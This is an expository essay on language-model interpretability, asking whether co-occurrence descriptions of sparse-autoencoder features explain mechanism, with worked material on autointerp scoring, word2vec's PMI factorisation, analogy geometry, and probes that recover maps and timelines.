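# Do co-occurrence descriptions of a language model's features reveal mechanism or restate training statistics?

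## Features, their descriptions and what counts as a mechanism

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Its inner workings are learned in training rather than designed, so researchers who want to know how it arrives at a prediction have to examine its parts and describe them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, does this for a very small model. One of the parts it identifies, labelled A/1/3450, is active on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active, so "Arabic script" looks like a good description of it.

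The description may not show that the network recognises Arabic and uses that recognition, though a reader can easily take it that way. It came from looking at passages, and in any corpus Arabic letters appear next to other Arabic letters, whatever a network does with them. Any quantity that rises with a few of those letters will therefore look like a detector of the whole script. Bricken and colleagues concede that their method could in theory pick up structure in the training data that has no bearing on how the network functions. Does a description of this kind show what a model computes, or does it restate regularities of the text?

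### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. It uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called the activation, and each entry in it is a neuron.

Many neurons are inconvenient units of analysis because they stand for more than one thing. One neuron in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons, and measure how far an activation extends along each. A feature is a neuron or direction that a researcher treats as one unit of what the model represents. The feature A/1/3450 is a direction in which 27 neurons have a weight of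 at least 0.1. The single neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small second network, finds such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each feature i on a long list:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths, using one direction dᵢ per feature:

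x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts w, d, b and c to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises using many features at once, so that each activation is written as a sum of a few directions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE that contains A/1/3450 to find 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons. The loss does not include the tokens the language model goes on to predict, so if a feature has a sensible effect on those predictions, that is new evidence.

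In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as only a number that varies. They reserve "concept" for the characteristic of a text that a description names, and call a feature interpretable when its values match the presence or absence of one concept. This match is a relation between the feature and texts, and what we can infer from it about the network is a separate question.

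### Writing a description and scoring it

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) set out the procedure that later work has mostly followed. It used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), at a cost of about $200 per million descriptions.

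They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, noted how strong the activity was, and asked a second language model what the passages had in common. Its answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, is the description. To score the description, they gave it to a model along with other passages and asked it to predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active.

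Researchers choose which examples to show the describing model and which corpus to take them from. Many use top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature is most strongly active. Paulo and colleagues found that these tend to produce concise descriptions that miss the feature's weaker activity, whereas sampling evenly across all strengths can produce descriptions too broad to be useful. The corpus also affects which features are active at all. In one large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9b, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were not active on any of the ten million tokens. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the average was 1%.

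An automated interpretability score measures how well a model that has only the description can predict where the feature is active. There are several ways to compute one:

- In *simulation*, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the true ones.
- In *detection*, the model judges whole passages and answers, for each, whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
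- In *fuzzing*, the passages arrive with certain tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks fall on tokens where the feature really is active.

A description can score well on one scoring method and badly on another. If it names the right word but not the context in which that word activates the feature, it will score higher on fuzzing than on detection.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it covers many inactive passages as well as every active one. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't". A test can expose the broad description only if it includes passages in which "stop" follows other words. Inactive passages drawn at random seldom contain "stop" at all, so the broad description can score well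 on a test that relies on them.

The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of passages, the describing model and the wording of the description. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on a small model, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, for both simulation and detection. Rewording a description changed those two scores far less. So the scores do depend on what a description means, provided the passages stay fixed, but a single score for a single feature is weak evidence even about when the feature is active.

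Even a perfectly steady score would measure only the agreement between a phrase and a pattern of activity. When OpenAI published the method, it warned that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a related distinction between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could would already understand the model. The description "Arabic script" is highly plausible, but that does not show whether it is faithful.

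### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have given "mechanism" a fairly definite sense. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, which changes the second cell's voltage. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation lies largely in how each stage produces the next, and it has a gap wherever nobody can say how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly not tried to state necessary and sufficient conditions. It also cites Stuart Glennan's definition, in which a complex system produces a behaviour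 through the interaction of its parts. The choice makes little difference here, since both definitions require parts and an account of what the parts do to one another.

A full mechanism for A/1/3450 would explain how the incoming tokens activate the feature through the model's weights, and how the feature then changes the probabilities of the next token. The description "Arabic script" labels one stage of this process but doesn't explain how any stage leads to the next.

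Predicting a feature's behaviour does not show what mechanism produces it. Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that a barometer predicts the weather without explaining it. His main case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the voltage spike in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations reproduce the spike closely, but Hodgkin and Huxley refused to call them an explanation. They had chosen some of the variables to fit the curves, and they said that quite different equations would probably have fitted as well. The explanation came later, when other researchers identified the proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. A feature description with a high simulation score is in much the same position as these equations. It summarises the feature's behaviour, and a differently worded description might summarise it equally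 well.

Craver distinguishes how-possibly accounts, which describe parts that would produce a behaviour if they existed, from how-actually accounts, which describe the parts that do produce it. "The network detects Arabic letters and then makes further Arabic letters more likely" is a how-possibly account until someone tests it. Craver also warns about filler terms, verbs such as "encode" and "represent" that stand in for an activity without specifying it. These terms are harmless as placeholders for later work, but they become a problem when people forget that they are placeholders. Descriptions of features make this easy to forget, because "this feature represents Arabic script" reads like a finding about the network.

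### Four questions about one feature

Much of the confusion over descriptions comes from running together four questions.

Passages are enough to determine when a feature is active. Feature A/1/3450 is active mostly on Arabic script, but in the random examples that Bricken and colleagues display, it is inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic definite article), where another feature is active instead.

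The input side of a mechanism is what makes the feature active. This could be the current token, the tokens just before it, or something the network has computed about the language of the passage, all of which occur together in ordinary Arabic text. A/1/3450 typically becomes active only on the last token of a letter that takes two tokens, so its trigger is more specific than its description. Someone reading a list of Arabic passages would miss this unless they looked at the individual tokens.

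A feature can be described by its effect on the model's output, but the inputs that activate it are a poor guide to that effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or might count sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a reader who saw only the inputs would not predict the effect. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description.

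*Why did training produce it?* An SAE feature results from two rounds of training, the language model's and the SAE's, and either could be responsible for it. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, trained an SAE on that model, and found a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with A/1/3450's. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, both models learned from the same corpus, so the result does not show how much of the feature is due to the text and how much to the task of predicting it.

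A co-occurrence description characterizes a feature by the words and passages in which it is active. It answers the first question directly and supplies hypotheses for the other three. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) want researchers to treat descriptions as hypotheses, and criticize the field for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. They note that top-activating examples can suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

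### Steering and ablation

The most direct test of the output side is an intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the model is running and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its strength to zero, while steering raises its strength and lets the model continue writing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes intervention from scoring. Its observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its description, and its intervention test checks whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles that concept.

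Bricken and colleagues set feature A/1/3450 to zero in one Arabic passage. The model's predictions of every token in Arabic script got worse, while its prediction of a full stop improved. They also steered the model by holding the feature at the highest value they had observed. They gave it the numbers from one to ten, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and its continuation instead fitted the feature's description. Together, these results show that the network uses the feature to predict Arabic script, which no collection of passages could have shown.

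The ablation is better evidence than the steering because it removes a feature that was active in its ordinary context. Steering turns the feature on in the middle of a count to ten, where it would never otherwise be active, and one of Craver's conditions for a real part of a mechanism is that it not exist only under contrived laboratory conditions. Strong enough steering will also make a model repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and then almost any feature has an effect that is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they measure by how much the model's output probabilities change.

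Even a clean result leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. Craver's example is Snell's law, which states how the bending of light depends on the angle at which it strikes the glass. Changing the angle changes the bending, but the law doesn't explain why light bends. Similarly, showing that a feature raises the probability of Arabic tokens doesn't fully explain how it does so. In Anthropic's model, only one layer is involved, and the path from feature to output is short enough to roughly read off the weights. In a model with dozens of layers, many more steps can occur between the feature and the output.

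### The word "court" and the subject of law

Ordinary text may reveal little about the input side of a feature's mechanism. As an invented example, suppose we sort 1,000 passages by whether they contain the word "court" and whether their subject is legal.

| | Legal subject | Other subject |
|---|---|---|
| "court" present | 490 | 10 |
| "court" absent | 10 | 490 |

The ten passages at the top right might be about tennis. The ten at the bottom left might report on a tribunal.

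Suppose the word triggers one feature and the legal subject triggers another. Each is active on 500 passages, and they are both active or both inactive on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. A describing model receives 20 passages drawn at random from those that activate the word feature. Each passage has a 98% chance of being legal, so the chance that all 20 are legal is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. In about two-thirds of such samples, then, the describing model cannot tell from the passages whether the feature responds to the word or the subject. With 40 passages, the number Paulo and colleagues use, this still happens more than two times in five.

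If the model chooses the description "legal subjects", the score will not show that it is wrong about the cause. In a detection test over the whole collection, that description correctly classifies 490 of the 500 active passages and 490 of the 500 inactive ones, an accuracy of 98%.

Marking the active tokens helps somewhat. If the mark always falls on "court", the description will probably mention that word. But the description may still be "the word 'court' in legal contexts", and the same 20 passages can't show whether "in legal contexts" belongs in it.

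Testing passages that contain only the word or only the subject is far more efficient than collecting more passages of the same kind. These could be a tennis report that mentions a court, or a legal passage with "court" replaced by "tribunal". If the feature is inactive after the replacement, the subject alone was not enough to activate it. If it is active on the tennis report, it did not need the subject. Changing the corpus can have a similar effect by accident, since a collection of sports news would often use "court" outside a legal context. These tests don't measure the feature's effect on the model's output. A feature that the word triggers might make "ruled" more likely as the next token, or it might help to complete "courthouse".

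### When both answers are true

A single description can both restate training statistics and reveal mechanism. Training rewards a network for matching the regularities of its corpus, so a feature that the network uses will usually follow some regularity of the text. For example, the description of A/1/3450 restates the fact that Arabic letters tend to occur together, and the ablation shows that the network uses that fact. Restating statistics can also be useful in itself. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for in headlines or congressional speeches, where the researcher wants to learn about the texts.

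The two claims need separate tests, and each test needs a baseline, a simpler system that shows what a result would look like without the claimed mechanism. For "restates statistics", the obvious baseline is word counts alone. The distributional hypothesis says that words found in similar contexts have similar meanings, so we should expect a table of counts to sort words into sensible groups. If such a table predicts where a feature is active as well as the description does, then the description's success is not evidence of anything beyond the text, though the network may still have a mechanism.

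Researchers can test the procedure for describing features by applying it to an untrained network with the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. None of this network's computation is learned, so if descriptions of its features score as well as descriptions of the trained model's features, a good score alone is not evidence of learned computation.

A test of whether a description reveals mechanism compares the model as it normally runs with the same model after an intervention on the feature, preferably alongside interventions on other features chosen at random. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built such a test by steering a model with the described feature and, separately, with two random ones. They then had a judging model pick which of the three sets of text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions written from passages that activate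 the feature generally did worse on this test than descriptions written from the tokens it promotes, but they were better at predicting which inputs activate it.

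## Word embeddings: features fixed by co-occurrence counts

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word wherever it occurs. The programs that learn embeddings are among the simplest language models. They are also the best case for explaining features by co-occurrence, because researchers can calculate the features from word counts without running the program.

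### Evidence about meaning, or a cause of it

The idea that word counts carry meaning comes from linguistics. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings have different distributions, that is, they occur in different surroundings. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear after "a cup of" and near "sugar", while "gravel" does not. J. R. Firth similarly wrote in 1957 that we know a word by "the company it keeps".

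The distributional hypothesis has two versions. Sahlgren (2008) quotes a 1965 version, which says that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, give the converse, that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Only the converse lets us infer meaning from text, but it is the less secure claim. "Hot" and "cold" share most of their contexts (weather, taps, soup) but have opposite meanings, so the converse holds only if "similar" means something like "of the same kind".

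Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, separates a weak version of the distributional hypothesis from a strong one. On the weak version, a word's distribution is evidence about its meaning. Whatever gives "coffee" its meaning, perhaps the experience of drinking it, that meaning affects how people use the word, so a linguist can find traces of it in a corpus. On the strong version, meeting a word in its contexts helps form the representation of its meaning in a speaker's mind. A good thesaurus built from a corpus supports the weak version but doesn't show whether the strong one is true, since the traces could look the same wherever the meaning came from.

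Describing a feature likewise doesn't explain it. Arabic passages are evidence of what feature A/1/3450 responds to, much as contexts are evidence of what "coffee" means, but they don't settle what produces the response. Lenci, in *What distributional semantics can (and cannot) tell us about meaning*, treats as an open question whether co-occurrence explains meaning or is only "a shallow proxy" for it. The claim that it explains meaning is hard to test in people because researchers can't repeat a person's childhood with different sentences, but they can change a model's training text and train it again.

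### The task word2vec trains on

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, the best-known embedding program, in 2013. In its usual form, it stores two vectors for every word. The word vector wᵢ represents word i itself, and the context vector cⱼ represents word j as a neighbour.

The program learns to tell real pairs of words from random ones. It forms a real pair from a word in the corpus and one of its neighbours. It then forms k random pairs, called negative samples, by keeping the word and drawing each partner at random from the vocabulary, drawing common words more often. For large corpora, Mikolov and colleagues recommend a k of about 5. For each pair, the program computes the dot product of the two vectors, x = wᵢ · cⱼ, and converts it into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that the pair is real. Training adjusts both tables to make these probabilities more accurate.

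The best value of x for a given pair follows from a short calculation. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the two words, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a real pair consists of i and j. The pair then contributes this much to the loss:

Pᵢⱼ ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) + k PᵢPⱼ ln(1 + eˣ)

The first term penalises doubt about real pairs and the second penalises belief in random ones. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when eˣ = Pᵢⱼ / (k PᵢPⱼ). Taking logarithms gives

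wᵢ · cⱼ = ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) − ln k = PMI − ln k

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) shows that word2vec's training task pushes the dot products of its vectors towards the values in a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), although word2vec never builds that table. PMI had been a standard measure of word association since about 1990, and earlier programs had built such tables directly.

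Suppose that "coffee" and "cup" each have probability 0.1 in a corpus. If they were unrelated, the pair would have probability 0.01. It actually has 0.04, four times as much, so its PMI is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With k = 5, the predicted product is ln 4 − ln 5 ≈ −0.22. The product is negative, even though the words occur together more often than chance, because the training task includes more random coffee–cup pairs than real ones. Real pairs occur at a rate of 0.04 and random ones at 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so only 44% of these pairs are real, and −0.22 is the product that converts to 44%. Two unrelated words would have a product of −ln 5 ≈ −1.61, which converts to a one in six chance that a pair is real. The products are informative only when compared with each other.

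### Which vectors training actually finds

The calculation assumes that each product can take its best value independently of the others, which is never true in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million products, but two tables with 200 numbers per word have only 4 million entries, so most products have to be compromises. The result also assumes that training reaches the minimum and that the program draws random partners in proportion to word frequency, when it actually flattens the frequencies somewhat. Pairs that never co-occur are also a problem, because their PMI is minus infinity.

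Levy and Goldberg therefore identified what word2vec would learn if its word vectors could be as long as needed, but not what it learns with 200 numbers per word. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result is far from the closest fit to the PMI table that 200 numbers allow. Most of the closest fit's capacity goes to matching the huge negative values of word pairs that hardly ever occur together.

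Their alternative is to simplify the loss before looking for its minimum. When x is small, ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8. Putting this approximation and its mirror image into the loss above, with k = 1, moves the best value of x to

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

The numerator is the actual co-occurrence minus the co-occurrence expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. For coffee and cup, it is 0.03 / 0.025 = 1.2, not far below the PMI of 1.39. The two measures nearly agree for pairs close to chance but diverge at the extremes, because M* is bounded between −2 and 2. The table keeps both word frequencies at 0.1 and varies how often the words co-occur.

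| Joint probability | Ratio to chance | PMI | M* | Predicted product for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.20 | −0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.64 | −3.91 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −2 | −∞ |

The last column comes from Levy and Goldberg's formula. To use M* with k = 5, we have to replace PᵢPⱼ with 5PᵢPⱼ throughout. For coffee and cup, this gives −0.01 / 0.045 ≈ −0.22, which matches the value in the last column to two decimal places.

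Karkada and colleagues then make two more simplifications. They use one table of vectors for both roles, and they weight the pairs so that each counts equally, which roughly imitates word2vec's habit of skipping very common words. The loss becomes, up to constants, the squared distance between the table of products and the table M*, and that problem has a known solution. Any symmetric table is a sum of patterns:

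M*ᵢⱼ = Σ λₘ φₘ(i) φₘ(j)

Each pattern φₘ is an eigenvector, which assigns one number to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue λₘ measures how much of the table it accounts for. With room for d numbers per word, the best vectors keep the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

The formula takes square roots so that the dot product of two word vectors has a full λ in each term. It requires those d eigenvalues to be positive, and nearly half of the 10,000 eigenvalues were positive in the Wikipedia table that Karkada and colleagues built. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the solution determines how the words are arranged relative to one another but not the directions of the axes.

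To measure how much the simplifications reduce performance, Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. They used three tests to compare its vectors with vectors calculated directly from tables of counts. One test is to complete analogies such as man : woman :: king : ?, and the other two compare the vectors' similarity rankings with people's.

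| Source of the vectors | Analogies solved | MEN similarity | WordSim353 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Leading eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Closest fit to PMI, negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Closest fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The baseline in the second row uses only a table of counts and some linear algebra, yet it does nearly everything the trained program does. Counting and solving took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, compared with twelve hours to train the models in the comparison. The method in the bottom row uses the same counts but fails. An explanation therefore has to identify which function of the counts the training task and limited capacity select, beyond saying that embeddings "reflect co-occurrence".

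The theory also predicts the order of learning. If training starts from very small random vectors, the patterns emerge one after another, and pattern m appears after a time of roughly (1/λₘ) ln(λₘ/s²), where s is its starting strength. The simplified program's curves match this prediction closely, and word2vec's curves follow it with some blurring between patterns.

### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

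A formula for the vectors doesn't by itself explain why they relate to meaning. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) separates the question of what embedding parameters learn from the question of how the learned values correspond to the meanings of words. Analogies are the most famous example of such a correspondence. If we take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word is often "queen", provided we exclude those three words, as the standard test does.

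Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this by treating each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, male or female, and noun or adjective. They assume that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near the word. How often two words co-occur, relative to chance, is then a product of one factor per attribute.

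For an invented example, take the context word "prince", which is royal and male. Let a royal partner multiply the rate of meeting "prince" by 1.8 and a non-royal partner by 0.2, and let a male partner multiply it by 1.5 and a female one by 0.5. The ratios to chance are then 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 for "king", 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for "man", 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "woman" and 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for "queen". PMI is the logarithm of these ratios, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

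ln 2.7 − ln 0.3 + ln 0.1 = ln 0.9

The left side is king − man + woman and the right side is queen. Going from "man" to "king" adds ln 9, and so does going from "woman" to "queen". Any attribute that all four words share contributes the same amount to each and cancels. The same equation holds for every other context word, with different numbers, so it holds for entire rows of the PMI table. Korchinski and colleagues prove that it also holds for the leading eigenvectors, because in this model each eigenvector is a weighted sum of attributes plus a constant.

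The raw ratios do not follow this pattern, since 2.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 is 2.5, not 0.9. In the model, vectors built from raw ratios give good analogies only if the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the vectors are short. Results from the Wikipedia counts are consistent with the model. On a benchmark of 19,544 analogies, vectors built from the logarithm did better than vectors built from the ratio, and they kept their accuracy as the vectors grew longer.

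*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) gave an earlier explanation, which placed words in a hidden space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that this would make all the meaningful eigenvalues equal, whereas the measured ones vary widely. In the attribute account, each attribute can have its own strength, so the eigenvalues can differ.

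It also explains a result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos removed from a corpus the sentences that contained both words of a related pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and embeddings trained on the remaining text still solved the analogies. In a model with eight attributes, the co-occurrence table has 256 words and 65,536 cells, and only 256 of those cells pair a word with its opposite in gender. Emptying them barely changes the leading eigenvectors, because "king" and "queen" still differ in how often they appear with other words. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on the Wikipedia table and found little loss of accuracy. Explaining the analogy by the sentences that contain both "king" and "queen" would therefore correctly trace it to the corpus but rely on the wrong counts.

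Real words fit the model only loosely. "Bank" has several meanings, so no single set of attributes describes it, and some attributes apply only within a category. The difference between paired words also doesn't usually follow one eigenvector. For pairs such as "went" and "going", Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of eigenvectors carried most of the shared difference, many of them related to history or change over time. They also found that "lands near" overstates how close the sum for Japan + (Paris − France) is to "Tokyo". As vectors get longer, the sum moves further from "Tokyo", but it also moves further from the competing words, so "Tokyo" remains the nearest.

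### How much the counts explain

Word2vec is so simple that most of the difficulties with feature descriptions don't arise. A feature is one direction in the space of word vectors, and its value for a word is the same in every passage. A researcher can print that value for all 10,000 words instead of relying on a sample of top-activating examples, which can mislead. The program receives only the word, so a feature that responds to "court" must be responding to the word itself and not to the subject of law. The trained program only computes a dot product, to which the feature adds one term, and converts the result to a probability.

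Given the loss, the length of the vectors and how training starts, the co-occurrence counts explain why training produced these features. Lenci's strong distributional hypothesis, that word distributions play a causal role in forming semantic representations, is disputed for people but true of word2vec by construction, because word2vec has nothing else to form its representations from. Sahlgren goes further and argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, but the derivation doesn't depend on that claim.

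The verbal descriptions contribute little to this explanation. Karkada and colleagues listed the words closest to each of word2vec's main directions. Those for the first direction are personal names ("jones", "scott", "gary"), those for the second relate to government ("council", "national", "republic"), and those for the third relate to geography ("adjacent", "located", "road"). Those for the hundredth include "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", and nobody has a good label for them. Yet the theory explains the hundredth direction in the same way as the second, as a pattern in M* with a smaller eigenvalue. The origin of a feature can therefore be known even when nobody can describe the feature, and the label "government" would not have led anyone to the formula.

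To solve an analogy, a researcher subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" after word2vec has been trained. The program itself uses the vectors only to predict whether two words really occurred together in the text. The attribute model explains why the researcher's arithmetic works, but it doesn't show that word2vec contains a mechanism for analogies.

### What fails in a transformer

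Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer can update a token's activation with information from earlier tokens. A transformer begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token. Pair counts still predict some of the geometry in later layers, including that of taxonomies, as Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. But the derivation for word2vec relies on conditions that don't hold in a transformer.

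A language model would need a far larger co-occurrence table than word2vec. Word2vec's task depends only on pairs of words, but predicting the next token depends on everything before it, so the table needs a row for every possible context. With 10,000 words and contexts of 31 words, it would have 10¹²⁸ cells, nearly all of them empty for any corpus.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, present a corresponding theory. Their table records which words ever follow which contexts in the training text. In a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the table's leading pattern separates plants from animals, and the next one helps to separate mammals from other animals. To get this result, they assume that each context's vector can be set freely during training, like an entry in a lookup table. They also rely on results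 for vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. By contrast, Google's Gemma 2 2B, a fairly small transformer, has 2,304 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

The assumption of free context vectors is the more serious one for understanding mechanism, because it leaves out how a transformer computes those vectors. A transformer computes the vector for each context from the tokens in it, using the same weights for every context, including contexts that never occurred in training and have no row in the table.

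Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a small example of what co-occurrence counts leave out. In static embeddings, the vector for "May" is out of line with those for the other months because its counts include uses of the verb, as in "it may rain". When they gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months alone, "May" stayed out of line through every layer. When they put "May" at the end of "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The pair counts for "May" are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

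## Months, cities and taxonomies inside language models

Transformers don't meet the conditions of the word2vec derivation, yet researchers keep finding arrangements in them that look as if they came from word counts. Months lie in a circle, years along a curve, and a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activation for its name. These arrangements match the structure of a calendar or a map, which exists outside the text, so they look like better evidence of what a model has learned than a label such as "Arabic script".

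### Circles, lines and maps

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, so it can cover a circle only with several features that point in similar directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues therefore grouped SAE features by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt each activation from one group at a time. They plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months, and another showed the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

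To exclude pairs of unrelated features that happen to share a plane, they tested whether some rotation splits the two dimensions into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but a circle doesn't, because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to two values. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score based on this test.

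A co-occurrence description would probably miss that the features are arranged in a circle. The top-activating examples for one feature might all contain "Monday". A description based on them would be correct about when that feature is active but would leave out its position between its neighbours. Someone would have to compare several features to see the circle.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for maps and timelines in Meta's Llama-2 models. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity, here from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They ran names through a model, took the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted the weights on some of the names. They then used those weights to predict coordinates or dates for the other names. The table gives their results for the largest model, Llama-2-70b.

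| Names | Number | R² | Error, block included | Error, block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

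R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The error for a name is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is, so guessing would give 0.5. A "block" is a country, a century or a similar unit that was either included in the data used to fit the probe or left out.

Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether a language model learns a massive collection of correlations, with no coherent model of what produced the text, or a compact "world model". They interpret their maps as support for a world model, or at least for its basic ingredients.

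Gurnee and Tegmark's controls show how much a probe can contribute to its map. If a model had only one yes-or-no feature per country, a probe could multiply each by that country's latitude and add the results. The map would look good, but its geography would come from the researchers' labels. To test for this, they withheld a whole country from the probe's training data. The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for larger and smaller regions could produce the same result.

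### A rough map from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had already recovered a rough map of US cities from word statistics. They expected writers to mention neighbouring cities together, so that Memphis would appear with Nashville more often than with Chicago. They took samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and measured how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were. For this they used latent semantic analysis, an older way of building word vectors from a table of words and paragraphs. A standard program then placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts lay close together.

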